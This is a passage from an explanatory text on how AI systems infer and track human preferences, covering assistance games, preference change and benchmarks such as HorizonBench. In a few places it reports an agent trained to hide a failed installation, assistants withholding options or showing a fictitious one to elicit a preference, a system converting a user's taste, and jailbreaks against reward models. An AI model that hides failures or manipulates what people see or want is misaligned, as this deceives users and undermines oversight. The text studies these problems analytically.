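| Model | What the person judges | Score of a clip |
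|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards in the clip | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$ |
| Cumulative advantage | How close each action came to the best one available | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[Q(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t)\right]$ |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards in the clip, plus what the person expects afterwards | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$ |

$V_*(s)$ is the value of a state if the robot acts as well as possible from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value if it takes action $a$ first. $V(s_T)$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow the clip, which may be wrong.

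In one example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and chooses between two clips of it moving. One shows a single step left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. The person chooses the step left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A system that uses cumulative advantage and assumes that the person knows how the grid works will infer that they value something on the left. A system that uses bootstrapped return can instead infer that the person wants the treasure and expects the left edge to lead to something good. It can then use its correct knowledge of the grid to take the robot to the treasure.

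Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must also imagine every future in the same way, and how a clip ends must have no permanent effect on how often each state occurs. Under these conditions, if a reward function and a value estimate together fit all the person's preferences between clips, the reward function is correct, even if the person is wrong about how the world works.

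They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through walls. The two made different choices, but the system recovered the same reward function from each. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a world with 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because $V(s_T)$ then cancels and only the rewards can affect the choice. Someone designing a set of comparisons could choose such pairs without knowing what the raters believe.

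The method also works for people who judge only what is in the clip, since their $V$ is zero. But if people judge how good each action was and have false beliefs about what actions do, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals. The theory also assumes that the clips show the person everything relevant.

### Pooling answers from people who differ

A company that trains a model on feedback usually pools many people's answers without telling the model who gave each one or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The empty tin in Maya's kitchen is one example. Others are a rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention and the instructions a rater followed.

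Suppose half the people in Maya's office love coffee and half love tea, and everyone always picks the drink they value more. A system learns a single ranking from their comparisons:

| Drink | Worth to coffee lovers | Worth to tea lovers | Average worth | Comparisons won, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Tea | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Cocoa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

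Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual reward model, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks options by the last column, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The rule puts cocoa first, although it is nobody's favourite, and nobody in the office holds the full ranking it produces. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the rule rewards broad acceptability more than strong support.

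The comparisons do not contain enough information to fix this. If each group's favourite were worth 2 instead of 10, everyone would make the same choices, but coffee's average worth would fall to 0.5, below cocoa's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average worth from such comparisons alone. A method can recover the ranking when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, which affects each option independently and in the same way.

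Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on everyone's feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. Ranking responses by their average worth to users would help those students, but they warn that giving great weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

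The Borda count also has weaknesses that voting theorists have long known about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can reject an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. The count also gives people a reason to lie. If the coffee lovers in the office claimed to prefer water to cocoa, all four drinks would tie, and coffee might be served.

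Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context by training the reward model to predict a range of possible values for each response instead of a single value. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged a chatbot's responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which raters were which. Visible features explained 89% of the variation in value when the model learned only from the helpfulness ratings and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when it learned from both. The drop showed that the combined data lacked information needed to explain the ratings.

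The ranges also helped with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that scored each response near the bottom of its range did so for 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful responses to ordinary prompts. This caution suits cases where a bad response does serious harm. It would not help in the office example, where the cautious choice is still cocoa and the right choice depends on who is asking.

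### When a person's uncertainty helps

Preferences are harder to infer when the person knows facts that the system does not. If the person is also unsure of the facts, their decisions can reveal more about what they want. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions that turn out to be right or wrong.

Suppose Maya passes a shop and wonders whether she has run out of coffee. Buying a bag she doesn't need costs her $c$, and going without coffee costs her $1-c$. We can scale the two costs to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects her decision. If she thinks the probability that she has run out is $q$, buying costs her $(1-q)c$ on average and not buying costs her $q(1-c)$. She should buy exactly when $q \geq c$.

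If she always knows whether the tin is empty, she will buy exactly when it is, whatever her costs are, so the system can't learn $c$ from her purchases. If she is often unsure, the system can look for how probable an empty tin has to be before she buys. If this is 20%, running out bothers her four times as much as an unnecessary purchase.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ after

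$$m \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how often she faces probabilities close to her threshold. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find her threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many fall near the threshold, the system needs about 740. If she is never unsure, $p_c$ is 0 and no number of decisions is enough.

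The result has demanding conditions:

- Each decision is a single choice between two options and does not affect later ones.
- A right decision is always better for the person than a wrong one.
- The person minimises their expected cost.
- The system sees the person's evidence and knows what probability it implies.
- Enough decisions fall close to the threshold.

Laidlaw and Russell relax the third condition. If a doctor consistently ignores some test results but makes the best use of the others, the system can still learn how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake. If the system does not know which results the doctor ignores, it needs more data, and the proof requires a further technical condition. They also show that assuming only that the person's decisions are close to the best possible is not enough.

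The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in a kitchen. Maya's uncertainty helps only if the system can identify what she was uncertain about. If she looked in the tin this morning and the system did not observe its contents, it will assign the wrong probability to her decision and misestimate her threshold.

### Why a helpful assistant might limit what a person sees

So far the system has only watched, but when it also acts, it can change what the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the world.

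In an assistance game, the assistant and the person share a reward function, which removes one reason for the assistant to hide things. In the examples of Lang and colleagues, RLHF could train an agent to hide a failed installation because hiding it made the log look better. Emmons and colleagues consider a similar installation that works half the time, on a machine that keeps no log by default. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person does best not to run the experiment, and gets 0. With a log, they can run it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, which reveals its failures.

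Yet the best assistant may keep some information from the person. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the first from the second. For example, a full photograph is more informative than a cropped copy, because nobody can restore the missing part from the copy alone. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

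The assistant may know something that it can tell the person only through its actions. Suppose someone asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, the graphics-card package. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software, but it can only remove items from the list. It does best to remove the versions that won't work, so that the person picks one that will. The assistant doesn't have this reason to remove versions if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send messages freely. In practice, messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

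Whether the shortened list gives the person less information depends on what they know about the assistant. Someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, and the person knows that policy, there is always a best pair of policies for the assistant and the person with no interference.

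An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone must choose between two computers with ordinary processors that differ only in brand. The person cares little about brand but a great deal about whether a machine is built for graphics cards, and the assistant will later have to choose a machine for them. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics-card machine, the person's choice will reveal which kind they prefer. This goes further than withholding information, because the assistant shows the person an option that does not exist.

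The person could make the trick unnecessary by using the choice as a code, for instance by picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics cards". That would be optimal play, but both sides would have to agree on the code beforehand. A free two-way message channel is a more realistic solution because the person can then state the preference directly.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells the person which setting is better and by how much, and a short summary tells them only which is better. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1, the summary is the better choice:

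| What the person reads | How they see the choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Half the time 1 against 0, half the time 7 against 0 | 3.86 |
| Summary | Always 4 against 0 | 3.93 |

With the manual, the person picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when little is at stake. The summary makes every choice look important, so they are wrong only 2% of the time. Messages cannot remove the summary's advantage, because neither side knows anything the other needs to hear. The advantage is small and depends entirely on the Boltzmann formula. It disappears if the person always picks the better setting, since both texts then give a return of 4. The manual's length is not part of the calculation, although it is probably the main reason real people prefer summaries.

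Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products while the assistant could hide some of them. If the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only did harm. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant had more information that the person lacked. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid all but one product and so made the choice itself.

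In this theory, a person who knows the assistant's policy can still hold accurate beliefs about the world, so Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception. Few users of a real assistant know its policy that well. A user who found that an assistant had hidden options from them could not easily tell whether it had done so to help. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference.

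### Finding good policies in practice

Emmons and colleagues note that finding the best pair of policies for these games is *NEXP-hard* in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. If the two sides share all their information, the problem becomes planning for a single agent with partial observability, which is probably easier but still intractable in general. Special cases can be much easier. For example, the procedure for communication games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* is efficient and lets the person and the assistant learn near-optimal policies separately.

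AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues used to build their Minecraft assistant, makes the problem manageable by fixing a model of how the person behaves. The assistant then has to find the best response to that model, rather than the best pair of policies for itself and the person. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed even on this simpler problem. An assistant often places a wrong block while it is unsure of the person's plan, so the assistant trained with PPO learned mainly that placing blocks tends to lose reward, and it built almost nothing.

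AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block the person wants in each position, what the person will do next, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations before it acts, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The network learns an approximate belief about the possible houses without listing them. The assistant trained with AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house itself, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

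The choice of human model mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one model that approximated Boltzmann-rational choice, and it predicted real players badly. After three minutes it had finished 79% of the house, while real people had finished 25%. Models that imitated recordings of five players predicted their actions much better but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with planning and matched both the players' actions and their speed.

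Real players rated the resulting assistant an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones itself.

This is strong evidence that a system can act well under great uncertainty about a person's goal. But only the goal is hidden in this game. Both players can see the blocks, so the assistant never has to work out whether a player acted on a false belief or on a fact the assistant couldn't see. The assistant also learned from thousands of simulated games in which its actions could be scored against the true goal, and few real tasks come with a record of the person's true goal.

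## How can a system tell that a preference has changed?

Suppose Maya has chosen coffee on 20 mornings in a row, and today she chooses tea. A system that assumes her taste never changes will hardly react. Twenty coffees put the odds that she prefers coffee at $e^{40}$ to 1, and one tea only lowers them to $e^{38}$ to 1. If she now prefers tea, she will have to choose it 20 times before the odds are even again, and the system will serve the wrong drink until then.

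People's tastes are often *non-stationary*, meaning they change over time, so old data may no longer reflect their current tastes. A system that allows for this has to decide how much weight to give a choice that doesn't fit the person's earlier ones.

### Four causes of one surprising choice

At least four things could explain why Maya chose tea, and each calls for different help. Her preference may have changed. She may have learned something, for example that coffee keeps her awake at night. Her surroundings may have changed, for example if the coffee ran out. Or she may have picked tea by chance, as a coffee lover does on 12% of mornings.

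To see how well her choices can tell them apart, suppose that each of the first three has a 3% chance of having happened just before the first tea, and that their effects last. She picks tea on 88% of mornings if her taste has changed or she has learned about her sleep, and on every morning if the coffee has run out.

| Explanation | After one tea | After two teas | After five teas | What would help her |
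|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference changed | 14% | 26% | 26% | Serve tea |
| She learned that coffee keeps her awake | 14% | 26% | 26% | Offer decaf |
| The coffee ran out | 16% | 34% | 49% | Buy coffee |
| Chance | 57% | 14% | Under 0.1% | Serve coffee |

After Maya chooses tea once, chance is the best explanation. A few more choices of tea rule out chance but do little to separate the other three explanations. A changed preference and a discovery about sleep predict the same choices here, so more tea never changes their relative odds. To separate them, the system needs another kind of evidence, such as what is in the tin, what she picks when decaf is available, or what she says about her sleep.

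Hidden facts cause much of this confusion. An observer who could see into the tin would find nothing odd about Maya's week. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that a system with hidden parts can look like one that changes over time or behaves randomly. Their examples of hidden parts in recommender systems include whether a user saw a recommendation and what the user was thinking.

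The system may have caused the change itself, perhaps by serving tea until Maya got used to it. That raises the separate problem of which preference the system should then satisfy.

### How fast should a system change its mind?

The simplest remedy treats Maya's taste as a hidden state that can change, like the contents of the coffee tin. Let $p$ be the probability that she prefers coffee and $h$ the chance that her preference switches before each choice. Before looking at a choice, the system computes

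$$p' = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

and then applies Bayes' rule to $p'$ as usual. With $h$ at 5%, the probability settles at about 99% after a run of coffees and cannot climb further, because she might always be about to switch. Before the next choice it drops to 94%. A tea then divides the odds by 7.4, which leaves 69%, and a second tea leaves 22%.

| Assumed chance of a switch before each choice | After 20 coffees | After one tea | After two teas | After three teas |
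|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 92% | 58% | 16% |
| 5% | 99% | 69% | 22% | 4% |
| 20% | 96% | 32% | 8% | 4% |

A system that adapts quickly also reacts to chance. A coffee lover whose taste has not changed picks tea twice in a row about once every 79 mornings, and each time the 5% tracker wrongly switches to tea. The 20% tracker switches after a single tea. These mistakes do little harm in Maya's kitchen, because one more coffee brings the 5% tracker back to 71% for coffee, whereas the fixed tracker can be wrong for weeks. They would matter more if the system had acted on one by cancelling her coffee subscription.

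The right value of $h$ depends on how often Maya's taste changes. A system could try to learn $h$ from her, but it would have to see her taste change several times, and most people do not switch drinks often enough for that.

### Detecting the moment of change

Other methods look for a *changepoint*, the moment when one pattern gives way to another. This is fairly easy in hindsight. If a user orders 20 coffees and then five teas, the changepoint falls between the last coffee and the first tea. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) splits a user's history in two at the point that makes the choices within each part as alike as possible and the two parts as different as possible. For simplicity, it assumes there is only one changepoint.

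A system that serves breakfast has to judge whether Maya's preference has changed while the data are still arriving. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for each possible length of the current "run", which is the time since the last change. Each morning, the run either grows by one or ends, and a new run starts from zero. Run lengths that predict Maya's choices well gain probability. After 20 coffees and two teas, a run length of two fits well because it covers only the teas. The system can then base its forecast mostly on the choices since the likely change, without declaring that a change has happened.

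Adams and MacKay assume that what holds after a change is independent of what held before it. This assumption fits a recalibrated machine better than it fits a person. If Maya switches to tea, she probably still likes her drinks hot and still dislikes sugar. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (2020) criticises changepoint models that have to relearn everything, and proposes a method that carries some information across the change.

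Many non-Bayesian detectors use a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better "something changed" explains the latest data than "nothing changed". For Maya, each tea multiplies that ratio by 7.4. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that a single odd observation can trigger a false alarm in such tests. Bayesian methods also estimate the probability that a change occurred, so a system can account for that uncertainty when it acts.

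Waiting for another choice often helps a system tell whether a preference has changed. After Maya chooses tea once, the 5% tracker puts the probability that she now prefers tea at 31%. Her next choice will raise that to 78% if it is tea or lower it to 6% if it is coffee. The simplest version of the method in *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts* must decide at once, so it can't use this extra evidence, but waiting for it risks serving one more wrong drink.

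### Short memories

A system can also adapt by counting only recent choices. If it counts Maya's last five, tea takes the lead after three teas, however many coffees came before. Someone who still prefers coffee will pick tea at least three times in five about 1.4% of the time, causing a false alarm. With a window of three choices, two teas are enough, but the false alarm rate rises to about 4%. With a window of 11, the rate falls below 0.1%, but the system needs six teas to detect a real change.

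*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) combines windows with belief tracking for a robot working alongside a person. The method allows for preferences that drift gradually, jump from one goal to another, or do both. The system applies inverse reinforcement learning to a short window of recent actions and uses the result to update its belief about what the person wants. It flags a change of intent if the new belief differs sharply from the previous one, while gradual drift updates the belief without being flagged. In a simulated environment, the method tracked changing preferences, and a robot could use it to improve the team's performance. Because the simulated teammate's changes of intent were programmed, this result shows that the method can detect the kinds of change it was designed for, but not that people's preferences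 change in those ways.

### Discounting old feedback in training

With a window, a choice counts fully one day and not at all the next. *Discounting* instead reduces the weight of evidence gradually as it ages. Preference data for language models need something of this kind, since companies collect comparisons over long periods and ordinary training gives old and new comparisons equal weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) notes that such training also treats a change in preferences as random error in the labels, which is the last row of the table of explanations.

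They adapted direct preference optimisation, the popular alternative to RLHF. In their version, a comparison made at time $t_i$ counts towards training at time $T$ with a weight that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ measures how strongly the model favours the person's preferred response, compared with a reference model, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability by the Boltzmann formula for two options. This $\gamma$ discounts the past, unlike the $\gamma$ that discounts future rewards. If a system discounted Maya's choices the same way, it would take 10 teas to outweigh her 20 coffees with $\gamma = 0.95$, and four with $\gamma = 0.8$.

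Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, an older language model with 7 billion parameters, using three datasets in which they had simulated a change over 100 time steps:

- Survey answers shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for ordinary training.
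- One reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.
- The labels moved from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones, either suddenly or gradually. Discounting again did better, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual.

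Discounting did not hurt performance when the labels did not change. Adding the time step alone to each prompt hardly helped, so the model did not learn to use time steps on its own.

These results depend on knowing roughly how much change to expect. For the dataset on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ using the date of the change, which a deployed system would not know. Their theory also assumes a known limit on how much preferences change in total. The experiments created drift by switching between countries or reward models, so no real person's preferences changed.

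Discounting also reduces the weight of all evidence at the same rate as it ages, even though some evidence should keep its full weight, such as a nut allergy that Maya mentioned once, two years ago.

### People who are still learning what they like

When someone is new to a choice, their behaviour changes even if their taste does not. A person who has never tried green tea cannot know how much they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes how such a person chooses by past experience rather than by their true reward, so their choices shift as they learn.

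Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, built this into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their system keeps one simulated learner for each candidate reward function and goes through the person's attempts in order:

1. It checks how well each simulated learner predicts the person's next attempt, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
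2. It works out what rewards the person would have received in that attempt under each candidate.
3. Each simulated learner learns from those rewards, as the person would have, before the next attempt.

Someone who is still learning how their actions affect outcomes can reveal more about their preferences than an expert can. If one action usually yields an apple and another usually yields a banana, an expert's choices provide evidence of which fruit they prefer. That evidence weakens as the link between action and fruit weakens, and it disappears when both actions yield each fruit half the time. A learner will still tend to repeat an action after it produces the fruit they like and switch after it produces the other, so the changes in their behaviour reveal their preference.

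Giles and Chan found the same effect in a small environment where the candidate rewards differed only by potential shaping, so no number of expert demonstrations could distinguish them. The system identified the true reward when it observed a simulated learner whose choices were fairly reliable. On a five-by-five grid, learners were more informative than experts when both chose erratically, but less informative when both chose reliably.

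The system has to account for the fact that the person is learning. Giles and Chan tested this using only simulated learners, on a grid with 25 candidate rewards that each started with a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by a learner, a system that assumed the learner was an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The inference was worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations. An imperfect model of learning was often good enough. For one kind of learner, the system gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong assumptions about how much the learner credited each action for later results. The simulated learners followed simple, known rules, so whether such a model would fit a real person remains open.

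*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that a system can still do nearly as well as the person when all that is known about their learning is that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. It does this by assuming the person's latest choice is best. It cannot infer how much better that choice is than the others, because a person who has settled on coffee may find tea worthless or almost as good.

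If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with estimates that approach their true tastes, the system can infer the rewards from how often they make each choice. It can include their early choices, because the early mistakes become a smaller and smaller share of the data and the average error shrinks to zero.

That remedy, the opposite of forgetting, counts every choice the person has made. It works for a learner, whose true reward stays the same, but fails for someone whose taste has changed, because their old choices accurately reflect a taste they no longer have. Using only a window of recent choices works tolerably in both cases, but for a learner it discards the early changes in behaviour that Giles and Chan found so informative.

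### How often do people's preferences change?

All of these methods need an estimate of how often and how much preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured this before building a test of AI assistants. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, giving 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it could plausibly alter. Two weeks later, they rated those six again.

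Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The share depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because people's ratings vary even when nothing has happened. The calculation leaves out cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings change on their own. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, the study suggests that most planned events leave preferences roughly unchanged, so an assistant that assumed a new preference after every piece of news would usually be wrong.

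### Do AI assistants notice?

HorizonBench tests whether language models can work out a user's current preference from six months of conversation. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in the style of Socrates, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later she asks whether being liked matters more than being respected. An assistant that replies with Socratic questions has remembered her earlier preference but has not recognised that it changed.

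Nobody can look up the true preference behind a real conversation, so Li and colleagues used a program to set what simulated users prefer and when life events change those preferences. Language models then wrote conversations to match. Each event has a 15% chance of changing preferences, in line with the survey, and a change affects two to five related preferences. The dataset has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns. Each question offers five responses, one of which fits the old preference if the preference has changed.

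They tested 25 models. The table gives the share of questions that each answered correctly, where guessing would give 20%.

| Company | Models and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (47.8%), Claude Opus 4 (45.1%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34.0%), Claude 3.5 Haiku (32.5%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32.2%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (23.0%) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2%), Gemini 3 Pro (40.9%), Gemini 3 Flash (25.8%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (22.8%), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9%), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.7%), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1%) |
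| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6%), GPT-4.1 (19.5%), o3 (16.5%), o1 (16.0%), o4-mini (15.3%), o3-mini (14.9%), GPT-5 (13.5%), GPT-5 mini (12.5%) |

Ten models did worse than guessing because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history. As a result, the response that looks best at first sight is usually wrong. A looser filter raised average accuracy by about 12 points.

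If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong responses, the outdated one would account for 25% of them. Its share was higher for all 25 models, averaging 29.2% and reaching 37.8%. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. The pattern is consistent across models but weak, and it varies with which of three language models wrote the conversations. The outdated response accounted for 38.2% of errors on the questions from o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on those from the other two. Accuracy was low even on unchanged preferences, at 27.9%, so change was not the models' main difficulty in this test.

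### Forgetting or failing to update?

A model could answer wrongly because it failed to retrieve what the user said or because it failed to infer from it that the preference had changed. To separate the two, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and kept only the conversations in each history that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. They gave the shortened histories to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

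| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence in which the user states the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

The shorter history did not help, so the models were not losing the evidence in a long one. Stating the change helped a good deal. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not simply matching words. When the models read only the relevant conversations, more than half of each model's errors were the outdated response. This is much stronger evidence of a failure to update than the 29.2% average across the 25 models.

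When the questions came within two weeks of the user's last mention of a preference, the models chose the outdated response in 47.7% of their errors. The models also behaved unlike a Bayesian tracker, because they were not reliably more accurate when the user had expressed the new preference more often than the old one, as happened in most histories. Three models wrote the questions, and on the questions from two of them, the tested models were less accurate in those histories.

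Some of the questions are ambiguous. Someone who becomes a chief executive may still prefer Socratic discussion, for example. Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions. A majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of the questions, and all three picked it for 70% (42 questions). On those 42, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history, but GPT-6 Astra still scored only 33.3%. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the shortfall, and more of it for Gemini 4 Argon than for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also got about half of the 200 questions wrong after the user had stated the change outright, so it failed to apply preferences that it did not need to infer.

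### What should a memory keep?

Many assistants cannot reread months of conversation, so they search it for relevant passages or keep notes. Neither method solved the problem in HorizonBench. When Li and colleagues gave five models only ten turns retrieved from the history, every model did worse, and Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. A search for passages that resemble a question about debating style will not find a conversation about a new job. For 18.5% of the questions, keyword search found the conversation about the event that changed the preference. Drawing turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

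Notes did better in *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents learn how a user likes to be helped, for example whether to ask before sending a message. Four simulated users each dealt with an agent over four months and changed their minds five times after something went wrong. An agent got credit for a change only if it chose correctly both before and after it:

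| What the agent had | Changes followed correctly |
|---|---|
| No memory | 11.2% |
| Three systems that retrieve past material | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| A file of notes that it always read in full | 25.4% |
| The user's current preference, stated outright | 98.3% |

The notes made agents worse at handling preferences that differed between work and private life. Agents with notes got both versions right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. The agents with notes had often recorded a preference without its setting and then applied it everywhere. A system that makes this mistake will wrongly infer that a preference has changed each time the user moves between work and private life.

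*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers other kinds of change. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences, which can appear, lapse or shift between tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. A system must infer these preferences from conversations and shopping records that also contain irrelevant or misleading activity. Some weaker models did better with memory than with the full history. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average success rate rose from 14.0% with the full history to 23.1% with notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best with the full history, at 45.6%, compared with 42.7% with notes and 42.4% with retrieval.

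A system can forget preferences at different rates by sorting them according to how long they are likely to last. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) distinguishes changes that are abrupt, gradual, recurring or tied to a context, and stores preferences in three layers. Without new evidence for a preference, confidence in it halves in about 69 days if it is stable, about a week if it is contextual, and a day and a half if it is a passing goal. A single remark cannot overwrite a stable preference. If a user who likes detailed explanations asks for brevity in a morning meeting, the system can record that preference for meetings only. When it is unsure which kind of change it has seen, it can ask the user.

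In tests with simulated users, CAPTURE accepted 83.5% of real preference changes and 8.9% of remarks that only looked like changes, such as sarcasm. A simpler memory that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7% and 41.2%. However, CAPTURE was trained on labelled examples from the same generator that produced the tests, and a real assistant would not have such examples. When judges compared responses with those of an assistant that did not personalise, CAPTURE won 71.5% of the time, a rival trained on the same labels won 69.3%, and the best method based on fixed rules won 66.1%. More than half of CAPTURE's lead over fixed rules therefore probably came from training on labelled examples.

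## Which preferences should a system serve if it can change them?

Suppose a system always knows exactly what Maya prefers and how its choices affect her. She values coffee at 2 and tea at 0, but after five mornings of tea she would value tea at 3 and coffee at 0. Over 30 mornings, coffee every day would be worth 60 to her. Tea every day would be worth nothing for the first five mornings and 3 on each of the other 25, for a total of 75.

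A system that tries to satisfy Maya as much as possible will therefore convert her to tea. Drinking coffee every day is worth 60 and tea 0 by her current taste, while coffee would be worth 0 and tea 90 by the taste she would acquire. The system already knows everything about her taste, so better tracking cannot settle which taste should count.

### Putting preferences inside the model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers anything about the person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$,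 and an action can change both the world and the person:

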